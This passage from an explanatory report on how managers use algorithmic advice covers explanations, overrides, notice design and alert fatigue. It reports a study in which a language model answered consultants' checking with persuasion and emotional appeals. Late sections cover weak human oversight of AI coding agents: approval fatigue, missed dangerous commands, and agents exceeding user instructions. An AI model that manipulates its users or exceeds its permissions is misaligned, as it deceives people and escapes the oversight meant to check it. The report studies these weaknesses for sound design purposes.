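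The written explanations seldom contained made-up facts. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole was somewhat irregular. A program that checks explanations against the facts could pass that sentence, because its fault is that it gives too much weight to an ambiguous sign. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

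Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7. Zewe's report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone is true of the averages, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance in this group.

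Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which is plausible because 320 medical students relied on the AI more in the same task. But the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with, and a physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. The physicians may therefore have followed wrong advice more often than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

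Written reasons helped physicians know when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. A manager with 200 prices to review could benefit as much from knowing which decisions to look at again as from getting a few more of them right the first time.

Explanations can also make specialists more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

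### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) has the most favourable result for written reasons. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, and every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and three other groups each received GPT-4's advice in a different format.

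| Format of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short comment | 2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

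Only the 12.2-point difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, which is the fairer measure of what the reasoning added.

Part of that advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received correct answers more often. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI support mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for correct advice. The reasoning itself probably helped, but by less than 7.2 points.

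Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain format, which gives limited support to their belief that the steps let radiologists spot the AI's errors. Radiologists shown the reasoning followed correct diagnoses more often, in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for the plain format. The reasoning seems to have worked mainly by persuading them to accept good advice. That was useful because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so most of them would have gained by following it more.

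The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it resembles the way physicians normally work. The researchers suggest that a list of named options seems complete and discourages people from thinking of others. Similarly, a manager whose pricing screen shows five possible prices for the coats may not consider moving some of the stock to a colder city.

### What earlier reviews found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier experiments and found that people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but no better than people who had the advice without explanations. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was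 better alone. Explanations made no detectable difference.

Most of that research came before companies began using language models to write reasons, so it mainly covers charts, scores and highlighted words. Explanations can also change individual decisions even when their average effect is near zero. In the skin experiment, if the AI had been right just under 58% of the time and the gains and losses had stayed the same size, written reasons would have had an average effect of about zero while still changing many individual answers.

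### Why the results differ

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less work than making the decision from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI completed a reading task and explained its answer. Checking the explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer. By contrast, a radiologist can check a claim about a mass against the scan in a few seconds.

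The 2024 results from MIT Solve fit this account. Written reasons raised evaluators' adherence to the AI by 12 points on subjective criteria but made no difference on objective ones, where evaluators could look up the facts. Evaluators whose mouse movements showed more engagement with a rejection on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when the AI gave written reasons. They may have used the reasons to find errors, but people who already doubted the AI may also have engaged more.

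Expertise helps mainly by making reasons easier to check. At MIT Solve, written reasons affected the 72 expert evaluators about as much as everyone else. But "expert" there meant a current employee, sponsor or reviewer of the organisation, and people cannot determine whether a project is original just by knowing the competition well. Physicians, by contrast, have established signs to look for and years of cases to compare them with. A job title or long service is therefore a poor guide to who can safely read persuasive reasons.

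Workload could matter too, because checking takes time. In their working paper, Lane and Boussioux (2025) link the extra reliance on written reasons to the high mental load of screening. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare busy evaluators with less busy ones, so it can't show how much the effect would shrink if people had more time.

The timing of the AI's advice also affects how much it influences people. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each photograph before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice first. They counted the participants who were right only on photographs that the AI got right. Seeing the advice first raised the share of such participants by about 8 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received written reasons. This measure is rough because each participant saw only a few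 wrong predictions and might have misjudged those photographs without any advice. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to point the other way, in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them early and did little when they came late. Both findings would make sense if early advice has more influence, which helps when the system is better than the person but can do harm when the person has relevant information that the system lacks.

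How accurate the AI is compared with its users may affect their decisions as much as any feature of the explanation. If the system is usually right and its users are not, persuasive explanations will improve the average decision, even if nobody checks anything. The same explanations will make decisions worse in cases where the system is weak, and a company that measures only the average may not find out which cases those are.

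### Which findings apply to managers

The MIT Solve result should carry over best to managers who screen many items on partly subjective grounds, such as supplier bids, job applications or ideas for new products. They work quickly, nobody tells them the right answer afterwards, and a rejected supplier never gets the chance to prove them wrong. A company has good reason to start by showing these managers the recommendation and the underlying facts, and to add written reasons only if a trial shows they improve decisions. If it uses reasons, it should check particularly closely for wrong rejections, for example by letting through a small random sample of the bids the system advised rejecting.

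The physicians' resistance to bad advice is less likely to carry over fully to managers. An experienced shop manager knows a lot about coats, but has no agreed signs that a price is wrong and rarely learns what another price would have earned. Even so, experienced managers probably resemble physicians more than they resemble lay people looking at moles, so the losses in the lay experiment suggest a risk mainly with new staff and unfamiliar products.

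Explaining a price is also difficult because managers can easily check only part of the explanation. The coat screen lists a €10,000 gain from extra sales if the price is cut, and a €14,000 loss on coats that would sell anyway. A manager can confirm both numbers with a calculator and may then feel they have checked the advice. But both depend on forecasts, and a calculator can't test whether 900 coats would really sell at €60. The explanation should label the 900 as an estimate and show the past price cuts behind it, so that the manager examines the number that could be wrong.

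Asking a chatbot to defend its advice does not replace checking it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business strategies. When they tried to validate its answers, it responded with more persuasion, including appeals to trust and emotion and large amounts of unrequested analysis. A manager who types "Are you sure?" into the question box should get the forecast's track record and the sales figures rather than a longer argument for €80.

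Researchers at MIT Solve suggest giving the reasons for and against a recommendation, Okoone reports, though they have yet to test this. The faithful explanation of the coat price already gives some of both, because it includes what a cut would gain and what it would lose. It could also list what the forecast leaves out, since Chan's loan experiment suggests that many managers won't think to ask. One sentence would be enough for the coats: "This forecast uses our own sales, the weather and our advertising, and has no information about other shops." A manager who has seen the closing-down sale could then allow for it.

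## How to get managers to check advice and override it well

Whether a company should encourage managers to override the system depends on what they know. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining products.

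*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), which gives the merchants' override rate as 71%, suggests that the difference comes from information. The tool has little sales history for a new part, so a merchant who hears what garages are asking for may have better information. For an old part, the tool has years of sales data and the merchant has less to add. This explanation fits the pattern, though a product's stage is only an indirect measure of what merchants knew.

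A company should therefore invite overrides where managers probably have information the system lacks, and make that information easy to enter. For a new style with two weeks of sales, the coat chain could ask managers what customers are saying about it. It could skip the question for a plain black coat it has sold for five winters.

### Predicting which overrides will help

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets the discounts, and managers who specialise in a category can increase them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested whether the company could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. They took the company's own forecasts of profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked overrides by the difference. Then they blocked overrides on randomly selected products.

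| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked half only (about 33,000 products, 15 days) | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| All overrides (from a range of about 650,000 products, 13 days) | +14% | −38% | No clear change |

The changes are relative to similar products where the overrides went ahead. The 237% is less dramatic than it looks, because some of these products would otherwise have lost money, which makes the base small. In the second experiment, blocking the higher-ranked half of overrides reduced profit. So the managers' overrides sometimes added value, and the forecasts could partly predict when.

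Blocking every low-ranked override would be risky, as the coats example shows. The system has no information about the closing-down sale, so it would predict that cutting the price would lose €4,000, when it would actually gain €5,000. A large predicted loss is a good reason to ask the manager what they know, but not to refuse the override automatically.

Zalando's managers were also limited to one discount per product across all countries, whereas the algorithm could vary it by country. Better software could remove that limit. Suppose the coat chain has ten shops with 100 coats each, and the closing-down sale affects only one of them. Cutting the price there gains €500, but cutting it in the other nine loses €400 each, so a chain-wide cut loses €3,100. The manager is right about the sale, but the override loses money because it covers too many shops.

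### Designs that prompt checking

Managers can use what they know only if they stop to compare it with the advice. Designers can encourage this in several ways, sometimes called cognitive forcing functions, but all of them require time or patience.

| Design | On the coat screen | Cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Enter a price, then see the system's €80 | An extra step for every product |
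| Delay | See the sales figures for 20 seconds before the advice | Waiting, even when the answer is obvious |
| Explanation on request | Click "Why €80?" to see the reason | Little, but many managers won't click |
| Partial explanation | See the forecasts and work out which price is better | Arithmetic, and possible mistakes in it |
| Evidence for and against | See the main points for €80 and for €60 | More reading |

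*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports discouraging results for having people decide before they see the AI's advice, although this seems the surest protection because people who have already reached an answer have something to defend. The study gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and finally saw the AI's answer again with one of six kinds of support.

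When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, participants abandoned the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). So they followed bad advice about as often as good advice. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, so overreliance might have been even worse without that initial answer. Xu and colleagues compared deciding first with seeing the advice first in their skin-diagnosis experiments and found no clear difference in final accuracy. But having managers decide first also creates a record of whether the system changed their minds.

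The six kinds of support had mixed results, and only 18 people tried each. Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's confidence alongside their own. Asking them to enter their confidence made them more engaged, by the researchers' measure, but not detectably more accurate. Questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect did not detectably improve accuracy either, and Chen, Luo and Sra suspect that the extra effort and scrutiny may have hurt performance. Whether explanations helped is unclear, because the paper's summary and its detailed results are inconsistent about which kind did.

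Offering explanations only on request saves time for managers who don't need them, but managers who do need them may not ask. Many people in Chan's loan experiment didn't ask. An explanation that contains essential information, such as that the forecast leaves out competitors, should be visible without a click.

A partial explanation gives the manager information relevant to a decision and leaves the conclusion to them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explored a version of this with 25 physicians who thought aloud while planning treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Besides treatment recommendations, the physicians saw items such as unusual features of the case and how colleagues had treated similar patients. Some items led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, and they valued information they didn't already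 have. The study describes how the physicians reasoned, so it doesn't show that patients would have received better treatment.

For the coats, a useful item might be that the small sizes have sold out in four shops. Leaving out the comparison of totals would be riskier, because a manager who watches stock might then cut the price without learning what the cut costs.

Showing evidence for and against each option addresses that problem, provided the system selects the evidence fairly. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), a trial that Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger entered in the AEA RCT Registry, includes a case in which the selection is unfair. A company has spent $90 million on an AI model that a competitor has already beaten, and the advising AI gives deliberately misleading advice to spend another $10 million on launching it. The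 advice includes a warning about bias, but it warns against stopping, even though the $90 million is gone either way. The trial, with 102 people in leadership roles, has finished but has no posted results.

A company can guard against slanted evidence by drawing the arguments for both options from the calculation. The case for holding the price of the coats is the extra €4,000 and the freedom to cut it next week. The case for cutting now is that it leaves 200 fewer coats to store and would be the right choice if sales at €60 exceeded 980.

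None of these designs suits a list of 200 prices. A 20-second delay on each would take more than an hour a week, and managers who have to enter 200 prices before seeing any advice will soon type whatever is quickest. For the ten products with the most money at stake, the same delay adds just over three minutes. The chain could ask managers to set their own prices before seeing the advice for those ten and a few others picked at random, so that it also learns how they handle ordinary cases.

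### An override form

An override tells the company that a manager disagreed, and the form should capture why. This is how a manager might fill one in for the shop opposite the closing-down sale:

| Field | Manager's entry |
|---|---|
| New price | €60 |
| Main reason | Competitor's sale |
| Where | Shop 7 only |
| Until when | End of the season |
| Expected sales, if known | 50 coats at €80, or 80 at €60 |

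The system can recalculate immediately. With those sales, shop 7 would take in €4,500 if it holds the price and €5,000 if it cuts it, so the system recommends the cut there and still recommends €80 at the other shops. The manager has corrected the forecast, and nobody needs to settle whether the manager or the system was right. If the manager can't estimate sales, the form should still accept the override.

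The "where" field prevents the chain-wide mistake, and the end date stops a temporary adjustment from distorting next year's forecasts. The list of reasons should be short enough to read at a glance, and each reason should lead to a different response.

| Reason | What happens now | What to do if it keeps coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stock or sales data | Correct the data and run the system again | Find out why the counts go wrong |
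| Competitor's sale or local event | Adjust the forecast for that place and period | Add such events to the system's data |
| Need the space | Show that a cut pays if space is worth over €20 per coat | Ask a senior manager to put a value on space |
| My own judgement | Accept the price | Test how these overrides perform |

Without the last option, a manager who has only a hunch will pick a false reason, and the company will look for a data error that doesn't exist. A comment box can record any reason the list omits.

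Reasons are also necessary because the same kind of override can have different causes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research at the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order. Workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended, because it didn't account for items that fold or compress. Others switched to larger boxes, possibly because these are easier to pack. Data about which items fold would fix the first problem, but better data won't resolve the second, which is a conflict between saving effort and saving cardboard.

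To find out which reasons deserve the most weight, the chain needs to know what would have happened without the override. It could follow Zalando's method and randomly leave the system's price in place for a small share of low-stakes overrides. In the first Zalando experiment, the managers didn't know this was happening. A company that wants honest answers on its form should tell managers about the test in advance and let them insist on their own price when they have urgent information. If overrides made in response to competitors' sales earned money and those based on judgement lost it, the chain could approve the first kind instantly and ask for a second look at the other.

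### Advice adjusted for likely adherence

Instead of trying to change what managers do, the system could take it into account. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, propose choosing the advice that produces the best results after overrides. When the manager's usual action is b, the average result of recommending action a is

θ(a) × V(a) + (1 − θ(a)) × V(b)

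where V is the value of an action and θ(a) is the probability that the manager follows a recommendation to take action a.

Suppose the coat chain's managers follow advice to hold the price at €80 40% of the time and otherwise cut it to €60. Holding the price yields €59,000 and cutting it yields €55,000, so recommending €80 yields an average of 0.4 × €59,000 + 0.6 × €55,000, or €56,600. A price of €70 yields only €58,000, but if managers follow that advice 90% of the time and otherwise cut to €60, recommending it yields an average of €57,700. That is €1,100 more than recommending €80, even though €80 is the better price.

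This depends on managers following some price recommendations more often than others. If they followed all of them at the same rate, even a low one, €80 would still be the best recommendation for a single decision, because the most valuable price would also give the highest average value. If managers follow a €70 recommendation 90% of the time, €80 is the better recommendation only if they follow it more than 67.5% of the time.

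In a series of linked decisions, even a uniform acceptance rate can change the best advice, because a manager may accept one recommendation and then handle the resulting situation badly. Following only part of a good plan can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a manager holds the coats at €80 for three weeks as advised, then panics on seeing 650 left and cuts the price to €40. If 550 more then sell, the chain takes €51,000 in total, less than the €55,000 it would have made by cutting to €60 at the start.

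Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice can lead to arbitrarily large losses if it assumes people will always follow it. In a simulation of machine maintenance, where staff who ignored the advice never repaired anything, such advice gave results up to 13% below the best achievable. When staff followed the advice more than 88% of the time, adjusting it for partial adherence brought no gain.

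The Alibaba research offers some practical support. After researchers changed the recommended box for orders that workers were more than 50% likely to overrule, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This adjustment was simpler than the formula. It may also have made the recommendations themselves better, if workers had been rejecting boxes that were wrong.

The method needs an estimate of adherence, but past behaviour is an imperfect guide to it. If a manager would have chosen €80 anyway, accepting that recommendation is no evidence of their willingness to follow advice. Adherence may also change as managers gain or lose confidence in the system. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if the adherence rate is uniform but only its range is known, planning for the lowest plausible rate gives the best guarantee.

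### Whether to disclose the adjustment

If the screen recommends €70 in this way, it should say that €70 is not the system's best estimate. Otherwise managers will assume it is, and those who would have followed advice to hold at €80 will lose the chain €1,000 without knowing there was a choice. An explanation that €70 brings in €3,000 more than €60 would be true but not faithful, because it leaves out that the system chose €70 over €80 by predicting what the manager would accept.

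Concealment could also stop working. A manager who discovers that the system moves its advice towards their own preferences may start to give that advice less weight, or reject reasonable prices in the hope of a better offer next week. Head office would see adherence of 90% and might conclude that managers now trusted the forecasts.

Disclosure may make managers less willing to accept €70, but adherence could fall from 90% to about 53% before being honest left the chain worse off than recommending €80.

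A better screen might show both prices: "Best estimate: hold at €80 (€59,000). If you want to cut, €70 (€58,000) is better than €60 (€55,000)." Suppose the 40% of managers who would have held still do, another 50% choose €70 and 10% cut to €60. The average is then €58,100, €400 more than with the hidden compromise. If everyone who would have held chose €70 instead, the average would be €57,700, the same as with the hidden compromise. These percentages are hypothetical, and the chain should test the wording, but showing both prices needn't cost it money.

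Another reason to show €80 first is that the simple averages leave out the value of being able to wait. If clearance prices cannot rise again, choosing the compromise gives up that option.

### Interfaces that press users to accept

Companies can also raise adherence by making recommendations tedious to reject. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords, of doing this. The lawsuit was mainly about competition and alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them align their rents. But the amended complaint, reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), also describes the interface in detail.

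According to the complaint, a property manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to refuse them one at a time. For each refusal, the manager had to give "specific business commentary", even when just keeping yesterday's rent. RealPage told managers that preferring another price wasn't enough and that they should cite something the model couldn't account for, such as nearby construction. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed the reason, and if the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to a regional manager, typically the property manager's boss.

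The software could also automatically accept recommendations that kept rent changes within set limits, which by default were 3% in a day and 8% in a week. The complaint alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to get reluctant landlords to switch this feature on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted no changes. The advisers then only had to persuade the landlords to widen the limits.

RealPage's question about what the model couldn't account for is similar to the one on the coat chain's form, but on that form the manager's answer changes the forecast. At RealPage, according to the complaint, the answer started an argument that the manager might lose in front of their boss. A manager in that position may accept a bad price even when refusing it would save the company hundreds of dollars, because the manager would have to face the argument and wouldn't get the savings.

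Despite this pressure, landlords accepted only 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023, if acceptance means a final price within 1% of the recommendation. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5%, and more than 85% were within 5%. The Department of Justice treats the figures for these wider ranges as evidence of the software's influence, but some landlords would have set a similar rent without it. A retailer that reports adherence should state how close a price must be to the recommendation to count, and compare final prices with those managers chose before they saw the advice.

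RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) involves no trial and no admission by the company, so the allegations remain unproven. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reported that the government was still defending the deal in court in May 2026. In a July filing, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered.

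The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the terms bar RealPage from impeding a landlord's ability to reject or override a price, requiring landlords to accept recommendations, or rewarding them for doing so. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. If the software limits how far prices can move, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases.

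These terms bind RealPage and respond to alleged coordination between competitors, so they don't prohibit a retailer from pressing its own managers to accept recommendations. They are still a useful checklist for retailers. If the coat chain gives managers an "Accept all" button, it should put a "Keep all current prices" button beside it. Managers' superiors should see patterns of overrides rather than a message about each one, and bonuses should not depend on following the recommendations. The chain can also ask managers to explain a random sample of their acceptances, so that agreeing with the system is not always the quickest way to finish.

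## Which automated decisions to report, and when

Managers can override only the decisions they know about. Some automated decisions go wrong because nobody is monitoring them, as in the two Amazon pricing failures that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite.

Two sellers' pricing software once raised the price of a 1992 textbook on fly biology to more than $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy, worked out how (Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software then set its own at 1.270589 times the new price. This raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $135 book passes $1,350 in ten days and reaches $23.7 million in about seven weeks. Neither seller seems to have noticed until the day after the peak. The mistake probably cost them little, since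 they lost at most the sale of one book.

The other failure lasted only an hour. On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices automatically, cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p. One toy seller, Martin Le Corre, found out when a competitor phoned him, according to The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. He took his shop offline immediately, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 of orders as dispatched, so he couldn't cancel them. The earliest RepricerExpress email quoted in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) went out at 9.33 p.m., an hour and a half after the fault ended.

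The £100,000 loss often cited from this case was Le Corre's rough estimate that weekend. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders, and *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (Smith, 2014) put the largest losses at about $30,000.

If Le Corre's orders arrived at an even rate, a notice that let him close the shop within ten minutes would have limited them to about 270. A minimum price in the software would have prevented all of them without needing anyone's attention. Companies should therefore block prices and quantities that can never be right, and use notices for decisions that need a person's judgement.

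### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways, or levels, of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) and adds the matching practical option for each of levels 5 to 9.

| Level | What the computer does | Practical option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | |
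| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval first |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Veto period |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Immediate notice or periodic digest |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Record on request |
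| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Notice sent by a rule |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

Researchers have criticised the scale for decades. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single line from human control to automation implies that more automation means less control. The example chain could automate every replenishment order and still let managers set spending limits, pause a supplier or stop all orders, which would give them more control than approving orders one by one. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

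The scale is also poor at predicting how people will perform. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined a meta-analysis that had found consistent effects across 18 experiments. Only four of the experiments used participants who weren't students. Those four and Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of nuclear plant operators showed little consistent pattern. Several airlines tried rigid levels and dropped them because pilots combine automatic features in ways that don't fit a fixed order of levels. When a speaker asked a workshop of drilling engineers whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

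For notices, the scale has two further weaknesses. Level 7 covers both a message within seconds and a summary on Friday, although only the message may arrive in time to stop an order. A good rule for sending notices (level 9) can also keep a manager better informed than a record nobody thinks to open (level 8), although level 9 sounds worse. The scale is therefore more useful as a list of options than as a ranking.

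### Choosing between the options

If approval is required first, the system prepares an order and waits for the manager to approve it. With a veto period, the system sends the order unless the manager objects by a deadline.

The choice between these two depends on which is worse when nobody answers. Suppose an unusual order would cost the chain €2,000 if it is wrong, while holding it over a weekend would lose €300 in sales if it is right. If p is the chance that the order is wrong, waiting for approval is better when

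2,000 × p > 300 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 13%. Below that, a veto period is better. The period has to fall within the manager's working hours, since a chance to object between 2 and 4 a.m. is no chance at all.

An immediate notice tells the manager about an order that has already gone out, and suits orders that the manager can still cancel or amend. A digest lists many decisions together, perhaps once a week, and takes less attention per order. It comes too late to stop most individual mistakes but can reveal patterns, such as a product the system keeps over-ordering. The system should also record every automated decision, whichever of the other options applies.

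### When a notice is worth the interruption

Choosing between an immediate notice and a digest means weighing a possible loss against the manager's time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces this approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who compared the value of acting alone with the cost of interrupting someone (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also credits later work on alerts that took account of how urgent a message was and how busy the person seemed). For a manager, the rule can be short. Notify now if

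chance of error × chance the manager catches it × avoidable loss > cost of attention

Suppose a wrong order would cost €500, the manager would catch half of the errors shown, and reading a notice and getting back to work takes four minutes, worth €4. If p is the chance that an order is wrong, a notice is worthwhile when p × 0.5 × €500 > €4, so when p is above 1.6%. If the manager gets so many notices that they catch only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to 8%.

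The avoidable loss is only what the manager can save by hearing about the decision immediately instead of later. If the chain could still recover €300 of the €500 after the Friday digest, an immediate notice would save only the other €200. With a 50% catch rate in both cases, the threshold would be 4%.

Notices can also lead managers to change orders that were right. If this happens to 2% of correct orders, at a cost of €100 each, it adds about €2 to the cost of each notice and raises the original threshold from 1.6% to about 2.4%. The threshold would be higher for managers who tend to override good recommendations.

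The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. The system's own confidence doesn't account for a wrong stock count, because the system treats the count as true. The chain could instead estimate the chance of error from how often similar past orders needed correction, grouping them by warning signs such as an unusual quantity or a count that doesn't match recent deliveries.

### How extra notices can hide errors

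The rule is applied to one notice at a time, but each extra notice can make the manager less attentive to all the others. Suppose a manager gets 20 notices a week, each with a 5% chance of a €500 error, and catches half of the errors. The chain then adds 80 notices a week, each with a 2% chance of a €500 error, which is above the rule's 1.6% threshold. The added notices would bring in €80 a week more than they cost if the manager still caught half of the errors, but with 100 notices to read, the manager catches only 10%.

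| | 20 notices | 100 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors among them | 1 | 2.6 |
| Chance of catching each error | 50% | 10% |
| Loss prevented | €250 | €130 |
| Cost of attention | €80 | €400 |
| Net result | €170 gained | €270 lost |

The manager now hears about more errors but prevents less of the damage. The chain should therefore estimate the catch rate for managers who receive as many notices as it plans to send, rather than rely on a trial in which they saw only a few.

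In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who checked actions by AI programming tools and became less reliable after a set number of reviews. The simulation used 125 actions. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, the safest policy sent 64% of actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, it can't show that real reviewers do.

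### Evidence from medical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have years of experience with this problem, which they call alert fatigue. In earlier studies, clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of computer alerts. Many dismissals were justified, but some led to serious harm.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. For example, clinicians who accepted 20% of reminders when they got three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

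The number of patients that clinicians saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance also did not steadily decline after the clinics introduced six new reminders, so people may not inevitably tire of an alert just because it has been around for a while. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which acceptance fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These are associations between clinicians' habits and the alerts they received, and a clinician who accepts an alert has not necessarily made a good decision. Even so, repeated alerts are an obvious place to start cutting. If the chain tells a manager on Monday that a supplier is late, it shouldn't repeat the message with every order that week. It can keep one notice open until the delay ends or gets worse.

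### Evidence from approval prompts

Fatigue leads people to click "yes" on approval prompts, just as it leads clinicians to dismiss warnings, because those responses let them get on with their work.

The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which can ask permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, perhaps because plans are easier to judge or give them more reason to disagree.

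An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, and in each session it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to promote the automated check as a replacement for prompts, so it has an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving. Unless the dangerous command was placed at random, those who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave less favorable figures for the automated check, which missed 17%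 of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The article advises against using the check in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

Participants were more alert in the experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond their instructions. The tasks and actions differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, and together the two experiments mainly suggest that catch rates vary a great deal between settings.

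Both groups of users were dealing with software actions, and Anthropic's were programmers. A shop manager might spot a strange order more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous line of code, or might be busier and look less closely. If managers caught only 5% of errors, an immediate notice about the €500 order would be worth sending only if the order had at least a 16% chance of being wrong.

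Hotel managers who received price recommendations from an algorithm found it hard to adjust prices because there were so many, according to the University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*.

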